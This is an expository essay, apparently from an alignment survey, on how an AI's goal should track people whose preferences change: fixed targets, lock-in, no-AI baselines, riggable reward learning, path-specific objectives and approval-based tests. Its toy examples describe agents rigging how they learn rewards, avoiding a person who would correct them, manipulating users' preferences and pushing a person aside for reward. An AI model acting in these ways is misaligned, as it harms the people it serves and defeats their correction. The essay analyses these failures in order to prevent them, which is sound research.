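Here ⌈G⌉ is the program's code, G* is the policy it follows, and ξ is a probability distribution over policies. The expression is the chance that a policy drawn at random from ξ would do at least as well on U as G does. If the chance is tiny, G is very good at achieving U, which is evidence that U is G's goal.

Editing the user later produces a different mind but cannot change which agent helped bring the AI into existence. The AI could still identify the wrong agent. If it came to believe that it was running inside a simulation, it might conclude that its most likely precursor was whoever ran the simulation. Its target would then change even though no one had altered a human.

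QACI (question-answer counterfactual interval) uses a much smaller piece of the past. Before launch, a person receives a question as a block of data, spends a fixed period on it, perhaps a week, and records an answer as a second block. The AI's goal refers to that period. The AI has to locate the two blocks in its model of the world, replace the original question with a new one, and calculate what the person would have answered. The imagined person can pass further questions to other imagined copies of themselves, which allows much more than a week of thought. The final answer specifies what the AI should pursue.

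The calculation uses nothing from the real person's later life, so the AI would gain nothing by drugging or persuading them afterwards. But the result depends heavily on who was in the room that week and on how well the AI can calculate a past that never happened. Tamsin Leake, who proposed QACI, objects to describing such formal plans as "detection and correction". The objection fits the design, because the answer is settled at launch. This also means that people who disliked the answer could not change it by objecting.

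PreDCA and QACI are therefore stronger than CEV against an AI that tries to move its own target, but they are no better at preventing what happened to Derek. If the person they identify wants people to behave in a certain way, the AI may have to change people to achieve that.

### Lock-in

Fixing Bob's preferences at the start works well because he starts out disliking conspiracy videos. Suppose instead that he is already a believer when the developers build the model of what he wants. The AI will show him the videos at every step, since his initial self scores each of them at 100. If he loses interest one day, he will score each video at −100, but the AI will ignore that score and keep showing them, which will turn him back into a believer.

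Carroll and colleagues call this *lock-in*. In Bob's case, the AI shows him the videos for the score they earn, and his return to belief is a side effect. The push would be deliberate if his change of mind interfered with the AI's goal. For instance, Bob might delete the app if he lost interest, so an AI whose goal was to keep him watching would have a reason to change his mind back.

Updating the model every year won't solve this if the AI has spent the year keeping Bob a believer, because he will tell the developers that he wants more videos, and the new model will match the old one.

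A better reply is that the original people may value the freedom to change. If Bob's initial preferences include being able to change his mind, an AI that serves them should not push him back. Many people do want this freedom for themselves and their children, so a fixed target that captured all their values would be less rigid than the example suggests. But if the original people want later people to have whatever they come to want, the AI can again do well by making those wants easy to satisfy. To prevent this, the original people's preferences would have to include a view on which changes should count, a question the AI's designers could not answer.

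### Old values and new technology

The complaint that values go out of date applies fully to a fixed target, because the target never changes. A century after launch, most of the people who set it would be dead, and an AI that protected its goal would enforce their veto against everyone alive, even on technologies the dead had never used.

Yudkowsky raises the same worry when he asks whether programmers should check CEV's results before letting it act. He imagines Americans from 1800 looking at the America of 2000, and thinks even many abolitionists would have recoiled from interracial marriage. Arbital gives the example of the ancient Greeks, who might have told a superintelligence to maximize glorious deaths in battle. These examples count heavily against using a plain snapshot of people's opinions, but much less against CEV, which is based on what the Greeks would have wanted if they had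 known more and heard better arguments.

Defenders of a fixed target can go further and deny that basic values ever need updating. On this view, new facts should change only *instrumental* goals, which people pursue as a means to something else, such as the diet Alice gives up when she finds out that it doesn't work. If a *terminal* goal, something wanted for its own sake, also changes, something other than learning has changed it, and people have no reason to welcome that. An AI with the original terminal goals and up-to-date facts could work out what to do about gene editing, because people already care about health, fairness and their children.

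This is a strong answer to the claim that old values can't guide decisions about new technology. But it requires someone to separate terminal goals from instrumental ones, and people often can't do this with their own goals. Eating keeps people alive, gives them pleasure and is part of family life, and few could say how much each matters. People also sometimes try to change desires that feel basic. Some pay for drugs that reduce their appetite, and many religious people want to change what they desire. An AI that protected every terminal goal would have to work against these people, unless it ranked the wish to change above the desire they wanted to lose.

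The original values also won't settle every question. Someone who believes in "one person, one vote" may never have considered what should happen if a person makes a thousand copies of their mind. More facts may not help, and the answer might depend on which argument the person heard first. When the possible answers vary widely, Yudkowsky's rule is to leave the matter open. That is sensible, but it leaves the decision to later people, whom the AI may have influenced by then.

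### Penalizing distance from the starting values

A compromise is to let the AI follow people as they change but charge it for how far they have moved:

U_λ = Σ_{t=0}^{H−1} [R_{θ_t}(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1}) − λ·D(θ_t, θ_0)]

D measures the difference between a person's current values and their original ones, and λ sets how heavily the objective penalizes that difference. One could estimate D by asking both versions of the person a large set of moral questions and adding up their disagreements, with more weight on the important questions. When λ is zero, the objective is the same as the real-time objective.

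If the penalty is 80 for every step at which Bob is a believer, converting him is the better policy only at horizons of 13 steps or longer, instead of three. A penalty of 90 or more makes leaving him alone better at every horizon, because the AI gets 90 more per step from Bob as a believer. A one-time penalty at conversion would only lengthen the horizon needed, as would a stronger objection from Bob. So the designer has to set λ in advance, high enough to outweigh the most satisfying alteration the AI could ever find.

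The same penalty would stop Diana's trainer from nudging her to exercise, unless D assigned a smaller distance to becoming energetic than to becoming a conspiracy theorist. A well-designed D might do that, but the decision about which changes are acceptable would then be hidden in the choice of distance measure.

Measuring from the values people held last year, rather than at launch, would leave more room for growth. It would also let the AI lead people to any values at all through small enough steps. Keeping the starting point fixed prevents this, but it again privileges the generation alive at launch, though to a lesser degree.

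A distance penalty is worse than the initial-reward objective in one respect, because it gives the AI a reason to prevent changes in what people want, while the initial-reward objective ignores them. The woman who wanted no children at twenty badly wants them at thirty-five. Even if the AI had nothing to do with her change of heart, it is penalized for the difference at every step, and it could avoid the penalty by talking her out of wanting them. A designer could penalize the AI only for the changes it caused, but that would require working out what she would have come to want without it.

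## Counting only changes that would have happened without the AI

A rule based on what caused the change would serve the woman who wanted no children at twenty and badly wants them at thirty-five well. Her assistant should help her have children if she would have come to want them anyway, but it should get no credit for satisfying the wish if she wants them only because the assistant talked her into it.

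Such a rule needs a *no-AI baseline*, which is how a person's preferences would have developed if the AI had done nothing. The AI scores its actions by the preferences people would have had in that baseline, even if they actually come to want something else.

The rule promises to let people grow up, learn and change their minds, which is the main benefit of serving people as they now are. An AI launched today would not hold their grandchildren to today's opinions. The rule also promises the main benefit of a fixed target, because the AI gains nothing by causing those changes when none of its actions can affect what would have happened without it. Designers also seem to avoid moral judgments, such as whether wanting children is better than not wanting them. They only have to decide whether the wish would have arisen anyway, which may be hard to predict, but evidence can bear on it.

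### A child who chooses which parent to ask

*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) studies an AI that learns its reward function while acting on it. In the paper's running example, a child's only decision is whether to ask the mother or the father which career to pursue. The child then adopts the answer as a goal. Banking is the easier career to succeed in, so the banker reward function gives 10 and the doctor reward function gives 1.

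Whether the child can manipulate the result depends on what the parents are likely to say:

- The process is *uninfluenceable* if the parents are certain to agree, with an even chance that both say banker or both say doctor. The right career is then a fact about the world, and asking either parent only reveals it.
- It is *unriggable*, but still influenceable, if each parent's answer is an independent coin flip. The chance of "banker" is one half whichever parent the child asks, so the child can't push the expected result either way. But when the mother would say banker and the father doctor, nothing settles the right career until the child picks a parent.
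- It is *riggable* if the child knows that the mother will say banker and the father doctor. Choosing a parent is then the same as choosing a career.

To state this formally, let h be the history of what the agent has done and observed, μ the environment it is in, and ξ its prior beliefs about which environment that is. A learning process gives each reward function R a probability P(R | h). It is uninfluenceable if there is some rule η, based on the environment alone, such that

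P(R | h) = Σ_μ P(R | η, μ) P(μ | h, ξ)

The agent's actions then matter only as a way of finding out which environment it is in. Being unriggable is a weaker condition. It requires only that the average reward function the agent expects to end up with,

Σ_h P(h | π, ξ) Σ_R P(R | h) R,

is the same for every policy π.

If an assistant serves Bob as he is now, and can predict what he will want both after a month of conspiracy videos and after a month without them, it is in the same position as the child who knows both answers.

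Rigging can be wasteful as well as manipulative. Suppose that asking the mother loses one point by either reward function. The child who knows both answers still asks her, because 10 − 1 = 9 is more than the 1 point from asking the father. But asking the father would have scored higher by both the banker function (10 against 9) and the doctor function (1 against 0). Armstrong and colleagues prove that any riggable process can be made to fail in this way by relabeling its reward functions. The best policy for the relabeled process is certain to score lower than some other policy by every reward function the agent might learn.

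An unriggable process avoids that problem but can still go wrong in other ways. Suppose a coin flip decides whether an agent plays chess as white and gets a point if white wins, or plays as black and gets a point if black wins. Before the flip, the agent can choose to swap the two rewards without swapping the sides. The chance of being rewarded for a white win is one half either way, so the process is unriggable. But the agent swaps the rewards and loses on purpose, because that is much easier than winning. An AI with similar influence over people could leave the overall mix of preferences in a town unchanged while shifting each preference to the people for whom it is easiest to satisfy.

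Armstrong and colleagues also prove that, given a large enough set of possible environments, any unriggable process leads to the same behavior as some uninfluenceable one. This offers limited reassurance, because the goal in the matching process can be very strange. In the coin-flip version of the child's problem, when both parents would say banker, the matching goal is one and a half times the banker reward minus half the doctor reward, which is not what either parent would advise.

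### What the envelope would have said

Armstrong and colleagues use a counterfactual to make any learning process uninfluenceable, and illustrate it with a goal written in an envelope. An AI told to pursue the goal that someone wrote in the envelope an hour ago can't change that goal. An AI told to pursue whatever goal the envelope contains in an hour can write its own. But an AI told to pursue the goal that the envelope would have contained in an hour if nobody had turned the AI on again gains nothing by writing in it, because its message wouldn't be evidence of what would otherwise have been there.

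The general method is to choose a default policy, work out what goal the AI would have learned by following it, and give the AI that goal regardless of what it actually does.

Armstrong and colleagues tested this on a four-by-three grid. Money lies just north of the agent's starting square, a stethoscope just south, the father one square west and the mother two squares east. The banker function gives 10 for the money, the doctor function gives 1 for the stethoscope, and each turn subtracts 0.1. The standard agent adopts the answer of the first parent it visits, and weights the two functions equally if it visits neither. The counterfactual agent's default policy is to go straight to the mother, so its goal is always whatever she would have said. The researchers trained both agents by trial and error, 1,000 times for each set of beliefs about the parents.

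| Beliefs about the parents | Standard agent's best policy | Score by its own reckoning | Score by the mother's answer | Counterfactual agent's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother says banker, father says doctor | Visit the mother, then take the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both say doctor | Ask nobody and take the money | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Two independent coin flips | Ask the father, who is nearer, and obey | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
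| They agree, on either answer | Ask the father and obey | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

In the first case, the standard agent already knows what the mother will say but has to hear it from her before the answer counts. In the second case, the agent can predict that either parent would tell it to become a doctor, so it avoids them both and takes the money. The second case is more worrying for a personal assistant, because one built the same way might avoid the conversation in which its user would tell it to stop.

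The counterfactual agent does well partly because Armstrong and colleagues define the mother's answer as the correct one. In the coin-flip case, someone who trusted the father would say that the standard agent had behaved perfectly. The experiment shows that an agent can follow a default, but it gives no reason to choose that default.

The method also makes correction difficult. Armstrong and colleagues accept that a learning process people can modify while the system is running will almost certainly be riggable. To prevent rigging, designers would have to decide many things in advance, including what counts as "asking" and who counts as a "parent".

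### Scoring actions as if people had not changed in response

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, apply a similar counterfactual to each of an AI's actions. They call a part of the world *delicate* if it is hard to specify a reward for it and easy to harm it through deliberate action. Examples include a person's preferences and political beliefs, and a market price that an agent could move but is legally forbidden to manipulate. Because it is hard to specify which preferences people ought to have, Farquhar and colleagues try to remove the AI's reason to control them.

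They use a causal diagram, with arrows from the AI's action to the things it affects and from those things to the reward. In a diagram with a single decision, an incentive to control people's preferences is possible only if a chain of arrows runs from the action, through the preferences, to the reward. A *path-specific objective* leaves that chain out of the score. At each decision, the AI:

1. takes some default action ā, such as doing nothing, as a point of comparison;
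2. predicts how the delicate state Z would develop after the default action;
3. predicts what each available action a would do to the rest of the world, while keeping Z as predicted in step 2; and
4. chooses the action with the highest score.

An ordinary agent maximizes the expected value of U(a, Z_a), where Z_a is the delicate state that its action will produce. The path-specific agent maximizes the expected value of U(a, Z_ā) instead. It may know that the videos would convert Bob, but it scores them using the reactions of a Bob who hasn't seen them, so his conversion can't raise their score.

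Designers can predict Z in several ways. The most principled is to simulate a default policy they trust. If they can't, they can use a rule of thumb for how preferences usually drift, or assume that preferences will stay as they are now. Earlier proposals to freeze a model of what the user wants are therefore special cases, as is the counterfactual method of Armstrong and colleagues.

Farquhar and colleagues illustrate the objective with an agent that wants to reach an ice-cream cone before it melts. The long path gets the agent there late, for a reward of 1. The short path would earn 10, but a person is standing in the way, beside a river. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river and takes the short path. The path-specific agent treats the person's position as delicate and scores its options as if the person will stay on the path. The short path then earns nothing, so the agent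 takes the long one. Under a score that also subtracts 11 for pushing anyone, which neither agent was trained on, the ordinary agent gets −1 and the path-specific agent gets 1.

The researchers then made the agents take a random action one time in ten, so the path-specific agent sometimes knocks the person into the river by accident. It then takes the short path, which is now clear. Farquhar and colleagues count this in the agent's favor because it adapts to what has happened without deliberately using people. It still averages 0.9 on the stricter score.

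The same flexibility is more of a problem in Bob's case. Suppose a friend turns Bob into a believer, and the AI's default action is to show him nothing. Bob now wants the videos, so the AI shows him one. That keeps him a believer, and the AI faces the same choice at the next step. The AI never gains from keeping him converted, but he stays that way because it starts each new prediction from Bob as he actually is, including the effects of what it has already shown him. Without the AI, he would have gone back to his original self after one step.

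### When nobody intends the influence

Farquhar and colleagues also tested path-specific objectives on a simulated recommender system designed by Krueger, Maharaj and Leike. The simulation has ten types of user and ten types of article. Small neural networks choose what to show, users who click become more likely to come back, and users grow more interested in whatever topics they see. Every ten steps, copies of the best-performing networks replace the worst ones, which favors networks whose users have become easy to predict. Farquhar and colleagues treated users' preferences as delicate but not their loyalty, because they considered it fair for a recommender to earn loyalty by making good recommendations.

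The simulation ran for 2,000 steps, with 100 random starting points. All three ways of predicting the delicate state reduced the drift in preferences compared with ordinary training. The recommendations stayed about as accurate, and training took less than 15 percent longer. A default policy of random recommendations worked slightly better than the two rules of thumb. A rival method repeatedly moved the networks between groups of users so that each network would benefit less from its own influence. This slowed the drift at first but led to more of it in the end.

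No version of the recommender stopped users' preferences from drifting. Even one that chose articles at random changed what users liked, because in this simulation people come to like what they see. An accurate recommender shows people the same topics more often, so it changes their preferences faster, whether or not it has an incentive to.

For this reason, Farquhar and colleagues stress that removing the incentive makes a system safe only if the delicate state is also *stable*, meaning that actions not aimed at it are unlikely to do harm. They compare a stable state to a puzzle box, which opens easily under the right pressure in the right places but survives being used as a mallet. They suggest that political beliefs may be fairly stable, because most people can think critically and are used to being influenced from many directions. They know of no way to prove that a state is stable, although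 a single counterexample is enough to prove that it isn't.

Armstrong and Gorman, in *Counterfactual control incentives*, criticize an earlier version of the same remedy, in which an AI that maximizes clicks has to evaluate its posts using a model of users' original opinions. Such an AI may still influence opinions systematically if the posts that score well also tend to change people. In an example from Farquhar and colleagues, the material a person finds most interesting, given their present view of the world, would also radicalize them. A recommender that aims only to interest them would radicalize them about as well as one that aims to radicalize them.

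*Incentives for Responsiveness, Instrumental Control and Impact* (2020) gives the two cases separate names. An agent has an *instrumental control incentive* when influencing something is a means to its goal, and path-specific objectives remove this incentive. It has an *impact incentive* whenever optimal behavior predictably influences something, even as a side effect, and path-specific objectives leave many of these incentives in place. Carroll and colleagues' broader definition covers both.

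The more an AI does, the less its indifference to changing people protects them. An AI with no incentive to change people probably won't change them much if it only recommends recipes. But one that reorganizes how people work, learn and meet each other will change them a lot as a side effect, and nothing in its objective makes it avoid the bad changes.

### Two objectives built on the baseline

Carroll and colleagues turn the no-AI baseline into two objectives for their model of changing rewards. Both use an inaction policy π_noop, which always does nothing. The *natural-shifts objective* is

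U_NS = Σ_{t=0}^{H−1} Σ_θ P(θ_t = θ | π_noop) R_θ(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})

Each step is scored using the preferences the person would have had by then if the AI had done nothing since launch. If the AI can't be sure what those preferences would have been, it averages over the possibilities.

The natural-shifts objective prevents the lock-in that a fixed target causes. Suppose Bob is already a believer at launch. Under the initial-reward objective, the AI shows him videos forever. But without the AI, he would return to his original preferences by the second step, so the natural-shifts objective uses his preferences as a believer to score only the first step. The best plan over five steps is to show him one video and then stop, which earns 100 + 4 × 10 = 140 points.

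The weakness of this objective is that it judges outcomes by the preferences a person would have had without the AI, even when their actual preferences differ. Derek would have kept dreaming of poetry without his assistant, so the assistant pushes him into the life he comes to hate, just as it does with a fixed target. Charlie, who thinks he should drink more water, fares worse than he did under the real-time objective, which left him alone. The AI now frightens him into drinking more, because the calm Charlie who would have existed without it would consider that a success, however anxious the real Charlie has become.

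The same failure occurs with clickbait. In the baseline without the AI, readers get ordinary news, so they still trust headlines. The AI scores each misleading headline by how those trusting readers would respond, so it shows only misleading headlines, even long after its actual readers have become disillusioned.

The *constrained objective* deals with this by forbidding influence altogether. The AI maximizes the real-time reward, but only among policies for which

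P(θ_0, …, θ_{H−1} | π) = P(θ_0, …, θ_{H−1} | π_noop)

so that the person must be exactly as likely to develop in any given way as they would have been without the AI. This covers side effects as well as deliberate influence.

| Case | Natural-shifts objective | Constrained objective |
|---|---|---|
| Bob, not yet a believer | Leaves him alone | Leaves him alone |
| Derek, the would-be poet | Pushes him to write | Leaves him alone |
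| Readers of headlines | Shows only clickbait | Shows ordinary news |
| Diana, tired on the couch | Leaves her alone | Leaves her alone |
| Charlie and his water | Frightens him | Leaves him alone |

An AI with the constrained objective avoids every harmful result in the table, but only by behaving exactly like an AI that does nothing. Carroll and colleagues regard this as the objective's main fault. Outside such small examples, the constraint might leave an assistant almost nothing to do. Moods and beliefs are part of a person's cognitive state, so helping someone recover from depression would break the constraint, and telling them news that changed their plans might too.

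A looser version would allow limited influence. Kanwal and Tran propose measuring the distance between a person's expected preferences under the AI's policy and under a reference policy, and limiting how far and how fast the two may diverge. Other researchers have tried penalizing recommenders for such divergence. Kanwal and Tran allow reference policies other than inaction, such as, for an educational AI, that of a human tutor, who also changes what pupils care about. This seems a more sensible standard for a teacher than doing nothing, but somebody has to decide which tutor is a fair comparison, and a tutor who drills pupils for exams would give very different limits from one who takes them to museums.

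### Whether there is a world without the AI to compare with

All of these proposals assume that "what would have happened without the AI" has one definite answer, but even for a single product it often has several. Researchers who study whether social media algorithms amplify certain posts need a neutral baseline for comparison. Carroll and colleagues report that many use posts in reverse chronological order, while others use a different recommender, random recommendations or no platform at all. Someone who scrolls through the newest posts and someone who has quit social media will probably come to want different things, so the same recommender could look harmless by one baseline and manipulative by another. In their clickbait example, Carroll and colleagues count showing ordinary news as the AI doing nothing, and they admit that this choice is somewhat arbitrary.

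When an AI affects a whole society, there may be no answer to what people would want without it. Any such baseline has to specify why there is no AI. If humanity had banned it, the people in the baseline would be the kind who ban powerful technologies, and their caution would probably show in their other values too. If the AI existed but took care not to influence anyone, its existence would still influence them, just as chess programs have changed how people feel about chess without being built to do so. People and AI would form one coupled system, so there may be no separate course of human development to use as a baseline.

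People also have no uninfluenced condition to return to. Parents, schools, religions and fashions shape everybody's values. The nearest thing to a natural upbringing might be life in a band of Paleolithic hunter-gatherers, and even those bands probably differed a great deal from one another. People's values just before advanced AI arrived would be far easier to document, but using them as the baseline would bring back the fixed target, which gives less and less guidance as new technologies appear.

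Some people would have no counterpart in the baseline. If an AI doctor saves Alice's life, Alice dies in the baseline, and after that she has no preferences there for the AI to serve. Children whose parents met through a dating app may also have no counterpart, and an uploaded copy of someone's mind would have none.

The baseline also includes every influence other than this AI's. If a rival company's recommender turns Bob into a believer, his new preferences would have arisen without this AI, so this AI should cater to them. When many companies run such systems, each can treat the others' influence as part of the natural course of events. All of them could follow the rule perfectly and still, together, change the preferences of a whole population. A designer could instead use a world without any of these systems as the baseline, but that requires the society-wide comparison that may have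 no answer.

Defenders of the approach can reply that a baseline doesn't have to be exact to be useful. A company could withhold its new recommender from a random group of users for six months, then ask both groups what they want to see. This would estimate the average change, not what each person would have wanted, but if the recommender were creating a taste for conspiracy theories, the company would probably find out. Carroll and colleagues defend their use of an inaction policy similarly. They think it helps with analyzing influence even where it is hard to define in practice, and that if an inaction policy is hard to define for some setting, that is a reason to be more careful about influence there.

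This reply is convincing for narrow systems. A recipe app is a small part of anyone's life, and people without it are easy to find. The reply weakens as a system spreads, because people who don't use it still talk to friends who do, read what those friends share and live under governments those friends help elect. The evidence also gets worse. According to *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, a recommender's suggestions contaminate the data used to train later versions, so a model of "natural" preferences built from those data would already contain the system's influence. Farquhar and colleagues note that experiments alone can't identify path-specific effects over more than one step. Designers have to add assumptions or rely on a simulation, which would have to predict how real people develop over years. The baseline is therefore most trustworthy for systems that could do little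 harm to people's values.

### Help that people would welcome

Even a perfect baseline would have a drawback. Carroll and colleagues point out that using either of their baseline objectives means giving up on an AI helping people become better than they would have been without it. That help is the purpose of some products, such as therapy chatbots, which people use because they want to change how they think. A good teacher likewise hopes that pupils will come to enjoy a subject they used to dread.

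Suppose an AI tutor follows the natural-shifts objective, and its pupil would have kept disliking mathematics without the tutor. The tutor gets no credit for any pleasure she comes to take in the subject. It may still teach her because she wants to pass her exams, and she may come to love mathematics as a side effect. But when she asks for harder problems, the tutor will still score them by how much she would have disliked them without its lessons. The constrained objective would forbid the lessons unless they could leave her feelings exactly as they would have been without the tutor.

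Diana loses out in the same way. Without her trainer she would stay tired on the couch, and tired Diana doesn't want to be nudged, so the trainer never encourages her to exercise. Someone worried about paternalism may accept that result, but it is harder to accept if Diana asked for the trainer last week because she knew she would feel this way. These objectives count her request only if tired Diana's scores happen to reflect it, since neither objective separately accounts for what people want to become.

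## Counting only changes that people endorse or make for themselves

The remaining answer would allow for requests like Diana's. It lets the value pointer follow good changes in people, including those the AI helps bring about, and ignore bad ones. The designer therefore needs a way to tell good changes from bad ones.

### Two people who come to love jazz

Daniel falls asleep at a jazz concert but suspects he is missing something. He spends several weeks listening closely and going to more concerts, and eventually loves jazz as much as the friend who took him. Elsa doesn't care for jazz either, but she joins a cult that venerates it. The cult uses psychological pressure and mind-altering drugs on its members until they love jazz too.

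Someone who objects to what happened to Elsa must be objecting to the way the cult changed her. They can't be objecting to her love of jazz, because Daniel loves jazz too, or to outside influence itself, because Daniel's friend influenced him.

People judge many other things by how they came about. An election can be fair even if a bad candidate wins, and a signature obtained at gunpoint is invalid even if the contract is generous. A pointer that worked this way would count Daniel's love of jazz and ignore the preference Elsa acquired in the cult. None of the other rules reliably does this. Following people as they are now would count both preferences, while fixing the target at the start would count neither. A no-AI baseline would count Elsa's if no AI ran the cult, and would ignore Daniel's if an AI had suggested the concerts.

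### Ammann's account of legitimate change

The example of the jazz lovers is part of an argument with three premises. The first is that human values are malleable. Ammann (2023) defends this in *Premise one* by looking at how people actually reason. Their values shift over a lifetime, they are often unsure what they value, and some deliberately try to value something they can't yet appreciate, as Daniel did. A commenter suggests settling this by polling people at various ages. A poll would show whether their answers change, but not whether the change is in their deepest values or only in their ideas about how to serve them.

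The second premise is that some changes in values are legitimate and others are not. Ammann uses "legitimate" as political philosophers do when they judge a government by how it came to power and how it rules. The word describes how values change, not whether the new values are good. Legitimacy may come in degrees, and some cases may be borderline.

The third premise is that AI systems increasingly affect how people's values develop. *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment*, a 2023 workshop paper that makes the same argument, concludes that designers have to prevent AI from causing illegitimate changes and from blocking legitimate ones.

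Ammann proposes judging a change by how much the person determined it, including whether they could slow, stop or redirect the process. Daniel began because he had an inkling that jazz was worth loving, and he could have quit at any time. Elsa may have chosen her first meetings freely, but the cult's methods then took away much of her ability to choose.

The case of a third jazz lover, Finley, is harder to judge. Finley had no view of jazz until a recommender system started showing videos about it, and was obsessed a few weeks later. Finley didn't set out to appreciate jazz, the system probably served the company's profits first, and such platforms can encourage compulsive viewing. But nobody coerced Finley as the cult coerced Elsa. Ammann concludes that the case has features of both legitimate and illegitimate change.

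To count as able to stop, a person must also be able to want to. Bob the believer can close the app whenever he likes, but he doesn't want to, because the videos have changed what he wants. A designer can tell whether an app has a stop button much more easily than whether a person is able to want to press it.

Recommender systems show how AI can cause illegitimate change. A recommender system is supposed to predict what people will like, and it can become more accurate either by learning about them or by making them more predictable.

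Ammann uses the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen's idea of *value collapse* to explain how AI could block legitimate change. Once people have a measure of something they care about, they pay attention to what it covers and notice less of the rest. Grades, for example, can draw students' attention away from curiosity. A recruiter who reads applications may find an unusual candidate and realize that the hiring criteria were wrong. An AI that applies the criteria more consistently would reject the candidate, and the company would never find out that the criteria were wrong. Likewise, an assistant that picks someone's next hobby based on what they already value is unlikely to suggest one that would teach them to value something new.

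The second failure matters because people have often been wrong about what is valuable, so they have reason to protect their chance to change their minds. An AI that merely avoids causing change could still fail this way, by leaving people stuck with their current values.

Requiring legitimacy rules out some good changes. If pressing a button would make everyone peaceful, an AI bound by Ammann's criterion could not press it, because the people it changed would have no way to back out. A reader of her argument compares some worthwhile changes to crossing a hanging bridge where stopping halfway is dangerous. Someone might approve of such a change both now and after ideal reflection, yet be unable to change course in the middle. Ammann sees the appeal of this argument but is wary of relying on what an idealized self would approve of, partly because there may be more than one such self. She thinks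 giving up on legitimacy risks much worse outcomes than missing some good changes.

Ammann calls the account preliminary and plans to test it against parenting and education, which will probably be hard cases for it. A four-year-old doesn't choose to learn to share and can't call off the lessons, but few people think parents are wrong to teach it. Adults present a related problem because, as another reader points out, rulers have stirred up nationalism for their own ends and employers have taught people to prize professional success. Ammann agrees that nobody can fully escape the ideas they grew up with. People reflect on their values with minds that others helped to form, so self-determination is always a matter of degree, and the account has no threshold for how much is enough.

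### Asking for approval before or after

Because self-determination is hard to measure, a designer might have the AI ask people whether they approve of a change. But a person may answer differently before and after the change. *Choosing for changing selves I* describes this problem for decisions such as whether to adopt a child or emigrate. People normally choose based on their values, but these choices can change those values.

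Suppose only approval given before the change counts. This protects Bob, who objects to becoming a believer, and lets Diana arrange her training in advance. But the AI can influence the answer through how and when it asks. It can describe a change by what the person will gain or by what they will lose, just as a doctor can quote a survival rate or a mortality rate. It can also ask when the person is most likely to give the answer it wants, since Diana said yes last week but says no when she is tired on the couch.

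Even if the AI asks honestly, people may answer without knowing enough. Derek approves of becoming a poet without knowing how much he will hate it. The test also permits lock-in, because if Bob is already a believer when the AI asks, he will approve of a plan to keep him believing.

Approval given after the change is better informed, because the later self knows what the changed life is like. Under this test the AI would have to leave Derek alone. But Bob the believer is glad he saw the videos, and Elsa is glad she joined the cult. The test rules out only manipulation that people later regret, so a more thorough manipulator is more likely to pass. In the extreme case, an AI could alter people so that they agree with anything.

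Requiring approval both before and after a change would rule out what happened to Bob and Derek. Elsa's case might still pass, because she agreed to go to the first meeting and she approves of the result. She never approved the result in advance, but the cult didn't need her to, as long as each meeting made the next one acceptable.

### A hundred approved steps

To prevent this, the AI could ask people to approve each step, judging it by the preferences they have at that point. Each step could be small, honest and easy to refuse. This removes most opportunities for trickery, but the AI could still lead people to an outcome they would have refused at the start.

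Suppose a person's values are a point on a line, starting at 0, and that each unit to the right makes the person easier to satisfy. Someone asked to move d units to the right scores the move at

2d − d²

where 2d is the added convenience and d² is the cost of becoming unlike themselves. A move of one unit scores 2 − 1 = 1, so the person accepts. They are then at position 1 and judge the next move from there, so it scores 1 again. After a hundred moves they have approved every step.

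| Distance moved | Current person's score for the next step | Original person's score for the whole move |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | −3 |
| 10 | 1 | −80 |
| 100 | 1 | −9,800 |

The original person would have objected at the third step, but by then the AI was asking a person whose preferences it had already changed. That person would not agree to go back at any stage, because a one-unit move to the left scores −2 − 1 = −3.

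This happens because someone can approve of the next step without approving of where the steps lead. The person at 0 approves of becoming the person at 1, who approves of becoming the person at 2, and so on, but the person at 0 may still reject the person at 3. Gandhi would refuse a pill that made him want to murder people, but he might accept a million dollars to take one that made him slightly more willing to kill. Taking it would make the next one a little easier to accept. He could sign an agreement limiting how many he takes, but his later self might no longer want to honor it.

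People's values can drift far through changes they approve, even if an AI has no incentive to change them. Suppose values vary in many ways, people accept any one-unit move, and each move goes in a random direction. After n moves, the typical distance from the start is about √n, so drifting 100 units takes about 10,000 moves. An optimizer that chose the direction could cover the same distance in 100 moves. Approval at every step therefore still allows slow drift, and much faster change if the AI gains from it.

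The same could happen to a whole society that shares its decisions with AI. A majority could approve of each change after careful thought, and the AI would be doing what people wanted throughout. Yet the society could end up with values that its founders would reject even after fully understanding them. Better predictions of what people at each stage would want on reflection wouldn't necessarily help. The final values might resemble only what people near the end would have wanted on reflection.

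Moral progress can also happen this way. Many people in the past would have been appalled by religious tolerance, and societies often reached it through steps that people at the time could accept. If the founders' rejection were decisive, we would have to condemn those changes too. So a large change in values isn't necessarily bad. But people can also approve every step toward cruelty, so their approval of each step doesn't make the whole change good.

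A designer could ask the original person whether they endorse the end result of a series of changes, as well as the next change. But that person may need a long education to understand the end result, and the education could shift their preferences toward it. Without the education, they may reject a change simply because it is unfamiliar.

### Requiring every version to agree

Carroll and colleagues propose a test that avoids choosing between earlier and later selves. The AI may act only if every version of the person that it could bring about likes the result at least as much as the result of doing nothing. For a policy π and a version of the person θ, let

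EU_θ(π) = E_π[Σ_{t=0}^{H−1} R_θ(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})]

be the total score that version θ would expect to give the whole plan. A policy is *unambiguously desirable* (UD) if

EU_θ(π) ≥ EU_θ(π_noop) for every θ in Θ

where π_noop is again the policy of doing nothing and Θ the set of cognitive states the person could reach.

Doing nothing always passes, because policies are judged against inaction. To avoid settling for inaction when something better is available, the AI must also choose a policy that is *Pareto efficient* among those that pass, meaning that no other passing policy is at least as good for every version and better for at least one. Carroll and colleagues call the combined rule ParetoUD.

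Carroll and colleagues illustrate ParetoUD with Taylor, who can't decide whether to become a cook or a teacher. The AI can persuade Taylor to take up either career or leave things as they are. Taylor would prefer whichever career he or she ended up in, but every version of Taylor thinks staying stuck is worst, so ParetoUD allows the AI to encourage either career. It doesn't determine which one, and Carroll and colleagues suggest that methods for group decisions might help share the gains fairly among the versions.

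One advantage of ParetoUD is that the AI can't gain votes by changing the person, because the original and every version the AI could create already have a vote. The AI also doesn't have to decide whether a score of 100 means the same thing to different versions, since it only compares each version's score for a plan with that version's score for inaction. Finally, ParetoUD rules out influence that neither the original nor the changed person wants, which the real-time objective can encourage.

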